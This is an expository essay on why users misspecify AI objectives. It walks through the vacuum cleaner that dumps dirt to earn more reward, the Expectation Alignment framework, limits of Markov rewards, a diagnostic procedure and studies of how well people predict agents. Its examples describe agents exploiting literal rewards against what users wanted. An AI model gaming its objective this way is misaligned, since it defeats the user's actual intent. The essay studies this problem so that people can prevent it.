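# Objectives Misspecified Because Users Misjudge the Agent

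## Why choosing an objective requires predicting the agent

An AI agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions to pursue an objective that someone gives it. The objective can be a goal (a set of facts that must be true when the agent finishes), a reward function (a rule that gives points for states or actions), a standing rule, or a written instruction. The user is whoever supplies the objective, such as a homeowner with a cleaning robot or the engineer who built the robot.

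An objective is misspecified if the agent can satisfy it as well as possible and still violate what the user expected. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) complain that most research on the problem concentrates on how unintuitive reward functions are for stating what one wants. They point to a cause they think comes earlier: a user chooses an objective by predicting what the agent will do with it, and that prediction can be false. When it is, the objective may be wrong even though the user knew what they wanted and had a language that could express it.

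### The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt

Russell and Norvig (1995) give the standard illustration in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In their example, someone judges a cleaning agent by how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warn in a footnote that a clever agent could then score highly by carrying dirt in from outside every morning and promptly removing it. In a later edition, the agent instead cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again.

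The later edition also describes a world small enough to write out in full, which is useful for introducing the vocabulary. It has two squares, A and B. The machine perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck, or do nothing. Reproducing the dumping story requires adding a fifth action, dump, which empties the machine onto the square beneath it.

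A *state* describes the situation at one moment: where the machine is, which squares are dirty, and whether the machine is holding dirt, which makes sixteen combinations. The *transition function*, $T(s,a,s')$, gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Here every probability is 0 or 1, though a real machine's suction sometimes fails. The *reward function*, $R(s,a)$, assigns a number to each action in each state. If the user wants to reward collecting dirt, the number is 1 for sucking on a dirty square and 0 for everything else. The *discount factor*, $\gamma$, is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, which keeps the total finite even if the machine runs for ever.

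These pieces, together with a starting state, make up a Markov decision process (MDP). A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes in each state. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected discounted total that any policy can achieve, and there may be several.

If the machine starts on square A with both squares dirty, the user expects it to suck, move right, suck again and stop. With $\gamma$ set to 0.9, that policy earns one point at once and another two steps later, for a total of $1 + 0.9^2 = 1.81$. A machine that stays on A, alternately sucking up dirt and dumping it, earns a point on every second step forever, for a total of $1/(1-0.9^2)$, or about 5.26. No policy does better, because each suck leaves the square under the machine clean, so the machine must take at least one other action before it can earn the next point. The dumping policy beats the policy the user expected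 for every discount factor above zero.

The textbook's remedy is to award one point for each clean square at each time step. If the count happens after each action, the comparison reverses:

| Policy | Reward for dirt collected | Reward for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Clean both squares, then stop | 1.81 | 18.1 |
| Suck and dump on square A for ever | 5.26 | 5.26 |

The later edition draws the general rule from this that designers should base the measure on what they want in the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave. This is good advice, but following it still takes some foresight. Under the clean-squares reward, a machine that finishes the job and then shuttles between A and B all day scores as well as one that stops, so the textbook suggests a penalty for movement. Average cleanliness is also ambiguous, because one agent can reach a given average by doing a mediocre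 job all the time and another by cleaning energetically and taking long breaks. A user who never imagined the second agent has not said which they would prefer.

Planning researchers often describe such a world in facts instead of points. Each action has *preconditions*, facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and *effects*, facts it makes true or false. A goal is a set of facts, such as "A is clean" and "B is clean", and any state that contains them counts as success, whatever else is true in it. A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state. If all actions are weighted equally, the optimal plan is the shortest, which here is suck, right, suck. This goal gives the agent no reason to dump dirt, but a machine able to push dirt under the door into the hall could also achieve it that way.

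### From a wish to an objective

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes how a user arrives at a reward function. Following earlier work, it treats a reward function as a means of specifying a task, not as an end in itself. The user starts with an outcome they want, such as a clean floor. They think of an objective that might bring it about and imagine what the agent would do if it pursued that objective. If they like the imagined result, they give the agent the objective. Otherwise, they try another.

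To imagine what an agent will do with an objective, the user needs some idea of which actions the agent has, what those actions cause, what situation it starts in, and how it chooses. The agent works out its behaviour from the actions it really has and its own model of their effects. The user and the agent therefore work from separate models of the world, and the user gives the agent only the objective.

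Mechergui and Sreedharan give two reasons for giving an agent an objective rather than a list of good and bad outcomes. The first is that a full list of expectations could be enormous, while a reward function may fit into a few lines of code. The second, which matters more here, is that people tend to leave out states they would object to but believe to be impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table. In the 2023 paper's example, a person who asks a household robot for tea will never remember to specify that it must make the tea with water, because they could not imagine anyone making it otherwise. Asking "are you sure that is all you need?" would not help, since the omission comes from what the person believes about the task and not just from forgetfulness.

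The tea example also shows that users can misspecify an objective without using a reward function. Mechergui and Sreedharan deliberately chose the simplest setting they could, in which the effects of actions are certain and the user states a goal instead of a reward. They cite psychological evidence that people naturally plan in terms of goals and subgoals, and goals have a simpler structure than rewards. Even so, to state a goal well, the user must understand what the robot can do and anticipate the plans it might come up with. Because the example is constructed, it shows that this error can occur but not how often it does, which experiments would have to measure.

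The chain is an idealised description of real people. Its proponents partly concede this, since they do not expect anybody to carry a set of numerical constraints in their head. People also choose objectives for reasons that have little to do with prediction. Russell and Norvig remark that measuring how clean a floor is takes more trouble than weighing the dirt, and a user might well choose the weight because a scale was available. That user is still betting that the machine will do something acceptable with the measure.

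### Three ways to end up with dirt on the floor

Suppose the machine is sucking up dirt and dumping it back out, and its user is unhappy. There are at least three possible explanations for why it was rewarded for the amount of dirt it collected.

In the first case, the user does not know that the machine can dump dirt. This is a belief error, a false belief about what the agent can do or what its actions cause. Without the dump action, the highest possible total under the dirt-collected reward in the small world above is 1.81, and the machine can reach it only by cleaning both squares as fast as it can. The user's arithmetic is therefore correct, and the reward would be a good one if the world were as the user believes.

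In the second story, the user knows about dumping, perhaps from watching the machine empty itself every week, but never considers how dumping would affect the score. This is a reasoning error, because the user has the relevant facts but fails to work out what would maximise the objective. Working that out takes a minute in a world of two squares, but nobody can do it by hand with thousands of states and actions. Even a user who knows every action individually may have no idea which combination is best.

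The third user foresees the dumping exactly but cannot set an objective that prevents it, because the settings offer no way to express "keep the floor clean". For example, the machine might have a scale in its dust bag but no sensor for the floor, so every reward the user can enter is a function of the weight collected. Better predictions would not improve the objective, because the problem is what the settings can express, though they might persuade the user to leave the machine off.

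All three users get the same behaviour from the same reward function, so watching the machine will not reveal which explanation is true, but the right fix depends on it. Telling the first user about the dump action may be enough. The second already knows about it and needs to see what follows from it, while the third needs a different way of stating the objective.

A user may also know about the dumping and see that it scores well on the objective, but assume that a vacuum cleaner is too simple to discover the trick. This is a false belief about how the agent chooses. Mechergui and Sreedharan acknowledge that people may often assume a robot has less cognitive ability than they do, but set the matter aside to keep their account simple. The user can also make a mistake at the last step, when they judge whether the imagined behaviour gives them what they want. If actions have uncertain effects,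 that judgement involves probabilities, which people handle badly.

### Where the idea came from

Warnings about machines that do exactly what someone asked go back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book from the early 1950s, he wrote that a decision-making machine without the power to learn would be "completely literal-minded". He said people should not let such a machine decide their conduct before they had examined the laws of its action, which amounts to asking them to predict what it will do. Learning machines did not reassure him either, because nothing obliges them to decide as we would. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.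 Wiener concluded that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

The idea of modelling someone else's mind comes from psychology. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, introduced the term "theory of mind" for attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because it yields predictions about behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee videotapes of a person struggling with problems (bananas out of reach, a locked cage), and it consistently picked the photograph that showed the solution.

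Around the same time, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman was watching people use pocket calculators. *Some Observations on Mental Models* reports that they pressed the clear button several times on machines that did not need clearing, and that one cautious woman avoided the memory for fear of wiping it. Norman's first two conclusions were that mental models are incomplete and that people have a severely limited ability to "run" them, which correspond closely to belief errors and reasoning errors. A few years later, *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) separated the designer's model of a system from the user's model, which users build from what they can see of the device and its documentation. Norman's own refrigerator had controls labelled "freezer" and "fresh food" that interacted, apparently because there was only one cooling mechanism behind them, and each adjustment took 24 hours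 to show its effect. Gaps in a user's model of an optimising agent can do more harm because the agent, unlike a refrigerator, searches for new ways to reach its objective.

AI researchers adopted mental models to make robots easier to understand. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) collects several years of this work, which is called human-aware planning. The agent keeps an estimate of what the human believes about it, and then either behaves as the human expects or changes the expectation by explaining itself. Such work usually took the agent's goal as given. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) instead treated the goal as something the user had chosen under possibly false beliefs, and used those beliefs to infer what the user had wanted. Their 2024 paper extended the account from goals to reward functions.

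## How to tell which specification error was made

Telling apart the three owners of the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner requires a precise account of what each believed, predicted and wanted. Mechergui and Sreedharan provide one in *Expectation Alignment*.

### The definitions

They divide a Markov decision process into the reward function and the *domain*, $\mathcal{D} = \langle S, A, T, \gamma, s_0 \rangle$, which consists of the states, actions, transition function, discount factor and starting state. The agent plans with the domain $\mathcal{D}^R$ (R for robot), while $\mathcal{D}^H$ (H for human) is what the user believes about the agent and its task. For simplicity, the two domains share their states and starting state, but their actions, transition functions and discount factors can differ. If a user does not know about dumping, $\mathcal{D}^H$ lacks an action that $\mathcal{D}^R$ contains.

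The user's wishes concern how much time the agent spends in certain states. The *occupancy frequency* of a state and action under a policy $\pi$ measures this, with later steps counting for less:

$$x^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

Summing over actions gives the frequency of the state, $x^\pi(s)$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies total 1. The paper's equations omit this factor, although they require every frequency to lie between 0 and 1. A policy's value is the sum of each frequency times the matching reward, divided by $1-\gamma$.

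An *expectation* is a triple $\langle S_e, \mathcal{O}, k \rangle$ consisting of a set of states, a comparison sign and a number between 0 and 1. "Never enter state $s$" becomes $\langle \{s\}, =, 0 \rangle$, and "visit $s$ at some point" becomes $\langle \{s\}, >, 0 \rangle$. Someone who wants a clean floor might require that the states with dirt on either square have a combined frequency of at most 0.3. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and both squares start dirty, a machine that cleans them as fast as possible leaves dirt for three steps, giving a combined frequency of $0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271$. A machine that keeps sucking up and dumping dirt on square A forever never cleans square B, so the combined frequency is 1. The user's expectations form the *expectation set*, $\mathbb{E}^H$.

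The last ingredient is the user's *planning function*, $\mathcal{P}^H$. It takes a domain and a reward function and returns the policies that the user thinks the agent might choose. Mistakes in reasoning enter here, because nothing guarantees that those policies really are the best ones. Three definitions follow:

- A reward function $\mathcal{R}$ is *human-sufficient* if every policy in $\mathcal{P}^H(\langle \mathcal{D}^H, \mathcal{R} \rangle)$ satisfies every expectation in $\mathbb{E}^H$, judged in the user's domain.
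- A human-sufficient $\mathcal{R}$ is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal for $\langle \mathcal{D}^R, \mathcal{R} \rangle$ violates at least one expectation, judged in the agent's domain.
- A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it satisfies every expectation in the agent's domain.

Under this definition, a reward is misspecified if one of several equally good policies breaks an expectation, even if the agent picks a different one. The definition is also narrower than everyday usage because it covers only rewards that look adequate to their users, so the vacuum owner who foresaw the dumping has not misspecified anything. An expectation-aligned policy may score poorly on the reward the user gave. Mechergui and Sreedharan think the agent should look for such a policy, or recognise that there is none, instead of maximising the reward as written.

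*Human-Aware AI* (Sreedharan, 2023) lists three asymmetries between people and AI systems, in knowledge, inferential capabilities and vocabulary. The list comes from research on explaining an agent's behaviour to people, but Mechergui and Sreedharan applied it to setting goals. An asymmetry in knowledge is a difference between $\mathcal{D}^H$ and $\mathcal{D}^R$, and an asymmetry in inference is a difference between $\mathcal{P}^H$ and what the agent computes.

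The definitions handle differences in vocabulary less well, because they assume that the user and agent describe the world with the same states. Mechergui and Sreedharan relax this assumption a little by letting the agent draw finer distinctions, provided that each of its states corresponds to one of the user's. But suppose the agent distinguishes a floor with no dirt from a floor with dirt under the rug, and the user has only one idea, "clean floor", that covers both. Sweeping everything under the rug then satisfies the formal expectation, even though the user will be annoyed to find the dirt there.

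### Two switches

The paper's main example has three states and two actions. An agent stands in front of two switches. One takes it to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and it can't act after that. The user wants the agent to end up safe but has mixed up the switches. Suppose the user believes switch 1 leads to safety when switch 2 does.

Mechergui and Sreedharan use this to prove that there can be a pair of domains and an expectation set for which every human-sufficient reward is misspecified (their Theorem 1). They argue that a reward acceptable to the user must make pressing switch 1 optimal in the user's model, and that any such reward will also send the real agent to switch 1, and so to the unsafe state.

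This is true if the agent earns points only for pressing switches. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the points for pressing each switch. The user will accept the reward only if $r_1$ is at least as large as $r_2$, but the real agent reliably ends up safe only if $r_2$ is larger than $r_1$, so no choice of values meets both conditions.

An alternative is to reward the agent for being safe. Each end state has a single action, waiting, and the agent gets one point for every step it waits in the safe state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that reaches the safe state after one step collects a discounted total of $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$.

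| Reward | Totals in the user's model (switch 1 / switch 2) | Totals in the agent's model (switch 1 / switch 2) | Where the agent ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for pressing switch 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Unsafe |
| 1 point per step in the safe state | 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 | Safe |

The user predicts that the agent will press switch 1. The agent presses switch 2 instead, but the user still gets the outcome they wanted. So the second reward is human-sufficient and not misspecified, and the example does not prove the theorem.

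The example needs the agent to have an action in the end states, and a reward can attach to that action. The paper calculates a state's frequency by summing over its actions. If the agent had no action in the safe state, there would be nothing there to reward, but the state's frequency would also be zero under every policy. The expectation that the agent should visit it would then fail in both models, whatever the user believes about the switches.

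An earlier version of the paper, Sreedharan and Mechergui (2024), *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch*, attached rewards to states and sketched a different proof. In that proof, the user wants the agent to visit at least one of several states. Some of these states cause the agent to slip into a forbidden state in the user's model, and others do so in the agent's model. A similar workaround is to reward all the wanted states and heavily penalize the forbidden one.

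The theorem is still correct. A trivial case shows this: if both switches actually lead to the unsafe state, every reward fails because the user wants something impossible. A more interesting example, which is not from the paper, is a machine that gives a single ticket to Ann or Ben. The user wants each of them to have some chance of getting it, so both outcomes must have a frequency above zero. The user believes that button 1 draws lots and button 2 always picks Ann, but button 1 actually always picks Ben and button 2 draws lots.

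Let $a$ and $b$ be the total rewards that follow when Ann or Ben gets the ticket, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ again be the rewards for the presses. The user accepts the reward only if drawing lots looks at least as good as picking Ann, and the agent reliably draws lots only if that beats picking Ben:

$$r_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) \;\ge\; r_2 + a \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) \;>\; r_1 + b$$

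Adding the two inequalities gives $r_1 + r_2 + a + b > r_1 + r_2 + a + b$, which is impossible. Yet each inequality is easy to satisfy separately, by favouring Ben in the user's model or Ann in the agent's. (Rewards that depend on the button and the winner together could get round this, by paying for button 1 when Ann wins and button 2 when Ben wins, but it is hard to imagine anyone writing such a reward.)

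### What is left of the case against a "true" reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan go too far when they conclude from the theorem that it no longer makes sense to talk about a true reward function. They say this rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which looks for a single intended reward behind the one the user wrote. But in the two-switch case, a point for being safe is a good candidate for the true reward, and it works in both models.

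The remaining problem is about evidence. In the user's model, rewarding the safe state and rewarding switch 1 lead to the same behaviour, so the user has no particular reason to prefer the one that would also work in reality. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) makes a similar point about robots that learn from people. If an expert shows a robot how to bake a cake and the robot will work in that same kitchen, it does not matter which of two rewards it learns, provided both produce the same behaviour there. A different kitchen may offer new options, and the two rewards can then lead to different behaviour. A user with false beliefs about the agent is in effect writing a reward for an imagined environment.

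*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a stronger result for rewards that can depend on where an action leads. If two environments differ in enough states, some kinds of data from one environment put essentially no constraint on the reward learned for the other. In the user's model, for example, switch 1 never leads to the unsafe state, so nothing the user does or chooses under that model reveals how many points that event should carry.

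This favours attaching rewards to outcomes rather than to the actions one thinks will produce them. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced the term "disentangled" for a learned reward that leads to the same optimal policy as the true one across a whole set of transition functions. According to a theorem in *f-IRL* (2020), a reward that is disentangled for every possible transition function must depend on the state alone. (This presumably assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state, since any true reward trivially agrees with itself.)

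But the advice reverses when the user cares about the actions themselves. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes two environments with the same states and actions, where an action that keeps the agent in place in one environment moves it to the other state in the second. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. If rewards can depend only on the state, each environment has a reward that works, but no single reward works in both, because the agent should settle in state 1 in one environment and in state 2 in the other. Giving a point for each prescribed action solves the problem. This reverses the two-switch example, but in both cases the problem disappears once the reward can depend on what the user cares about.

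Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for richer rewards, and they conclude that a designer must know exactly which environment the agent will inhabit. The ticket machine example supports this conclusion. Still, a designer can write the wrong reward through an ordinary mistake, without having the unusual kind of wish that no single reward can express.

### Tasks that no reward can express

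A rival diagnosis is that the user predicts the agent's behavior correctly but can't express the task as a reward. Abel and colleagues study which tasks a designer can convey to a learning agent through a *Markov* reward, which depends on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on the earlier history. They consider three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that policies produce. For each type, they prove that some tasks can't be captured by any Markov reward.

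Their central example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one state. For instance, a robot might paint room 1 and then room 2, each either red or blue. The user wants the rooms to be different colours but doesn't mind which is which. The state records only which room the robot is in. Capturing the task exactly requires red-blue and blue-red to tie for the highest total, with red-red and blue-blue strictly below them.

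Let $R_1$ and $B_1$ be the discounted points for painting room 1 red or blue, and $R_2$ and $B_2$ the same for room 2. The two acceptable policies earn $R_1 + B_2$ and $B_1 + R_2$, and the two unacceptable ones earn $R_1 + R_2$ and $B_1 + B_2$. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. This is true even if the user knows everything about the robot and predicts it perfectly. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the transition function does not help either.

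This is not rare. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were harder to express, though they caution that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

Bowling and colleagues showed in 2023 that a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference obeys five axioms, according to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026). Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility, and the fifth is an axiom about time called temporal γ-indifference. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three kinds of task that people might care about: pursuing several objectives at once, avoiding risk, and "modal" tasks, which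 concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

How much this matters to a user depends on what they need from the reward. Abel and colleagues require all the acceptable policies to be optimal, whereas Expectation Alignment requires only that every optimal policy be acceptable. A user who just wants two different colours can get them by rewarding red in room 1 and blue in room 2. More generally, giving one point for each action that a given deterministic policy prescribes always makes that policy optimal.

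I would not dismiss the theorem on those grounds, though, because real agents often fall short of the optimum, and then the ranking of the other policies matters. In Abel and colleagues' example of a grid with a goal and a fire, "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish an agent that stands still from one that walks into the fire.

The user can get around the limit in two ways, both of which rely more on prediction. One is to reward the actions of a single good policy, which requires the user to know a policy that is good for the real agent. The other is to enlarge the state, for example by recording the colour of the first room, so that the reward can depend on it. Mechergui and Sreedharan do the same for users who want the agent to visit states in a certain order. Enlarging the state works if the user has noticed that the history matters and can change what the agent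 keeps track of.

### A diagnostic procedure

The procedure below, which is based on the definitions, may help identify which error a user has made. It is a proposal, not an established or tested method.

1. Ask the user what they wanted and what they thought the agent would do. Check too that the agent received the objective the user meant to give it, since Expectation Alignment does not cover typing mistakes or bugs in the reward code.
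2. Check whether any policy satisfies the expectations in the agent's model. If none does, the user has made an impossible request, and no objective will fix it.
3. Otherwise, find the optimal policies for the objective in the user's model and again in the agent's model, and compare both with the expectations.

| In the user's model | In the agent's model | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Satisfied | The objective is fine. If the agent still misbehaved, its model of the world is wrong or it failed to optimise. |
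| Satisfied | Violated | Belief error |
| Violated | Violated | Limit of the language if no objective the user could enter would work in the agent's model; otherwise a reasoning error, if the user predicted success |
| Violated | Satisfied | The objective works by luck, and may stop working when the agent or the user changes. |

The vacuum owner who does not know about dumping made a belief error, because the best policy in their own model cleans both squares, while the best policy in the machine's model dumps dirt. For the other two owners, dumping is the best policy in both models. If the settings include a reward for clean squares, the owner who expected a clean floor made a reasoning error. If the settings only allow rewards for weight collected, the diagnosis for both owners is a limit of the language.

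The user who confused the switches and rewarded switch 1 made a belief error. The safe state is reachable, so the request is possible. If the user can only reward presses, a point for switch 2 would work, but the user will reject it as long as they have the switches mixed up, so the belief has to be corrected. If the user can also reward end states, changing the objective is enough, even if the user is still wrong about the switches.

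Errors can also occur together. An impossible request usually involves a false belief, since few people ask for what they know to be impossible. A user can also have false beliefs and reason badly from them. A violation then appears under both models, and the false belief is easy to miss. One way to check is to correct the user's false beliefs and let them choose again. If the new objective also fails, their reasoning needs attention too. A user who understood the machine but thought it too stupid to find the trick will look like one who reasoned badly, and the only way to tell the two cases apart is to ask the user why they expected the result they did.

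Abel and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms, manageable for small problems, that either produce a reward that captures a given task or report that none exists. They extend these to several environments at once by combining the constraints from each. In principle, one could apply the same technique to the user's model and the agent's model, with a separate list of acceptable policies for each, to find out whether a single reward would serve both. A failure would not rule out a reward that is good enough for the user, because the algorithms require a closer match than most users need.

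Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the agent already has the user's model, but in practice someone has to find out what the user believes. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, suggest a way to look for expectations the user hasn't stated. In their example, a tourist asks for a plan to get to an art museum, expecting to cross the river and walk through the city centre, but the agent plans a route on the metro, which the tourist doesn't know exists. The paper uses the term *bottleneck* for a state that every successful route must pass through. Users have no reason to ask for something they believe is unavoidable, so a state that is a bottleneck in the user's model but not in the agent's is a good candidate for an unstated expectation.

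### Users who have not decided what they want

All of this assumes the user has expectations before the agent starts. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often turn to AI without well-formed goals and work out what they want as they go. Someone who asks for an essay may not have settled on an argument, and the AI makes that decision for them when it writes a polished draft. On this view, even methods that ask clarifying questions are mistaken if they assume the user has a fixed intention to recover. Jo and colleagues draw on a range of behavioural research, but they tested two such methods only qualitatively and do not estimate how often the problem occurs.

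The name comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom and falls asleep while it floods the room. The choice is odd, because Mickey surely had a firm expectation that the room would not flood, rather than being undecided about it. He never stated that expectation, and he failed to predict what the broom would do. Most requests probably involve both indecision and unstated expectations. For example, a person can be unsure what an essay should argue but quite sure that it should not invent quotations.

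Expectation Alignment can accommodate part of this. The expectation set does not have to rank every outcome, so a user who has ruled out only a few things has a small set that many policies satisfy. Users also do not need to be able to list their expectations, because Tulli and colleagues assume only that people can recognise a state they want when asked about it.

The test fails when the user has no answer even then, or when their answer depends on what they have just seen. Jo and colleagues warn of anchoring, where an early output shapes what the user goes on to want. Showing people a simulation of the agent could have the same effect, which is why their expectations should be recorded first. If someone discovers that they dislike a result only after seeing it, they had no earlier expectation for the objective to violate, so they made neither a belief error nor a reasoning error. They need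 a chance to think, and perhaps to try a few options that are easy to undo, before they commit the agent to an objective.

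## How well non-experts predict what an agent will do

Diagnosing a bad objective starts with asking the user what they thought the agent would do. Researchers have asked a few thousand people versions of this question, and how well people seem to predict the agent's behavior depends a lot on the form of the question.

An experimenter could test in four ways whether a vacuum cleaner's owner can predict what it will do when rewarded for the dirt it collects. The first is to show the owner three videos and ask which behaviour the reward would produce. The answer is easy to mark, but if one video shows the machine dumping its dirt to collect it again, the owner only has to recognise the trick, which is easier than thinking of it. The second is to pause the machine and ask for its next action. This yields many answers per person, but people can guess a single move without foreseeing the machine's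 overall behaviour. The third is to pay people for accurate guesses about a quantity, such as the dirt collected in an hour. This gives them a reason to think and reveals the size of their errors, but it only works if a number can summarise the behaviour. The fourth is to ask the owner to describe in their own words how the machine decides what to do. The description may reveal a false belief nobody thought to ask about, but someone has to interpret and score it. An owner may also correctly say that the machine acts to get as many points as possible without realising that this leads it to dump dirt.

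### Goals and rewards in three small tasks

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, used the video method to compare goals and rewards, the two main kinds of objective. They built three simulated tasks: a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to deliver a passenger without running out of battery. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions, all with deterministic effects. To state a goal, participants ticked the facts that had to be true at the end. To state a reward, they filled in a grid with the points for taking a given action while a given fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot was holding the suitcase.

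Fifteen people saw a correct goal or reward and predicted the agent's behaviour by choosing the matching video from three. Fifteen others watched a video and wrote a goal and a reward to produce the same behaviour. Everyone worked through all three tasks with both kinds of objective, so each group gave 45 answers for goals and 45 for rewards. Two smaller follow-ups repeated the writing exercise with changes.

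| | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the behaviour (15 people) | 42 of 45 (93%) | 41 of 45 (91%) |
| Writing the objective, main study (15 people) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Writing, with videos that mark facts becoming false (5 people) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Writing, suitcase task only, points for facts alone (15 people) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

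Guessing at random would give 15 correct predictions out of 45. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer about 40 times, which is still very good.

The writing results surprised the researchers, who, like the participants, had expected people to do better with goals than with rewards. Most of those who wrote objectives (87%) called goals easier, and they spent an average of 82 seconds on a goal, compared with 149 on a reward, but they got most of the goals wrong.

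The participants' most common mistake was to include intermediate steps in the goal, which should describe only the end state. When the robot picked up the suitcase and later put it down somewhere else, people ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase", which is true only partway through. No plan can achieve such a goal, because the robot can't end up both holding the suitcase and having put it down. This is less of a problem with a reward grid, because a good reward can include points for things that happen along the way.

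The paper's table of results labels every wrong answer "gave subset", meaning that the participant listed too few facts, but according to the text, 75% of the wrong goals contained incorrect facts. The text also gives "0.027%" as the share that left facts out. There were only 37 wrong goals, so this is presumably the fraction 0.027, or one goal.

In the first follow-up, Rani and colleagues added animations to show when a fact became false, and the difference between goals and rewards nearly vanished. In the second, participants gave points for facts alone, without actions, and scored the same on goals and rewards. The researchers conclude that having actions in the grid had helped people write rewards. But the share of correct rewards rose from 47% to 67% when the actions were removed, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The second follow-up used only the suitcase task, though,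 and the paper doesn't give separate results for that task in the main study, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

### More is ticked than needed

Rani and colleagues also measured two milder faults. They call an objective underspecified if unintended behaviour would satisfy it equally well. An overspecified objective picks out the intended behaviour, but a smaller objective would too. They measure an objective's size by counting the facts in a goal or the non-zero entries in a reward grid.

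They predicted that people would mostly underspecify, and found the opposite. In the main study, 6 of the 8 correct goals and 16 of the 21 correct rewards contained more than they needed. Four rewards were underspecified, and only two goals and one reward were as small as possible. In the follow-ups, every correct answer was overspecified. (The scoring treated an incomplete goal as wrong, so only rewards could be both correct and underspecified, but hardly any of the wrong goals were incomplete anyway.)

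This is compatible with Mechergui and Sreedharan's claim that people leave out whatever they can't imagine going wrong, like the person who never tells the robot to make tea with water. The participants here had just watched the behaviour they were supposed to produce, and the screen listed every fact they could use, so they didn't have to come up with any on their own. Ticking a few extra boxes is a natural precaution in that situation, and it does no harm when the extra facts are true at the end anyway. In a larger world, an unnecessary requirement could rule out a better plan.

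### Is misprediction the root cause?

People in the study predicted the agent's behavior correctly more than 90% of the time, yet they still wrote many bad objectives. Taken at face value, this suggests that the trouble lies in writing objectives down rather than in predicting the agent.

The evidence against misprediction is weaker than it looks, because different people did the two tasks and nobody predicted what their own objective would lead to, which is where Mechergui and Sreedharan think the error occurs. Someone who ticks "the robot is holding the suitcase" presumably expects the robot to pick up the suitcase and then carry on with the job. That prediction is false, even if the same person could match a correct goal to the right video.

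This false prediction is unusual, however, because the participant knows what the robot can do but misunderstands what a goal means. The first follow-up supports this interpretation. Marking the facts that became false taught people nothing new about the robot's abilities, yet they then got most goals right, although only five people took part. Misreading the notation should therefore be counted as a separate source of error, alongside false beliefs about the agent and failures of reasoning, and a clearer screen may be enough to fix it.

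False beliefs about the agent had little chance to appear because the tasks were tiny, the effects of actions were certain, and participants could see all the facts and actions. The study therefore cannot show how often such beliefs spoil an objective in a real kitchen. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and list most of these limits themselves. A better test would have the same person write an objective, predict the result and then watch it. If people foresaw their own failures, that would count against misprediction as an explanation.

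### Forecasting an agent that has learned from experience

Prediction gets harder when the agent's policy comes from thousands of rounds of practice. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who were not studying computer science and had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple war game that it had practised 30,000 times. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack something in one of four quadrants. Participants predicted which quadrant it would choose and explained why, then saw what it did.

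One group saw nothing more. A second also saw maps of which parts of the game most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw bars showing the points the agent expected from each option, broken down by type (damage to enemies, damage to allies and so on). A fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

People who had seen both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither. Some descriptions were subtle. For example, eight participants noticed that the agent expected penalties for hurting its allies even when it was attacking enemies. This expectation was left over from training, when the agent had sometimes attacked allies at random.

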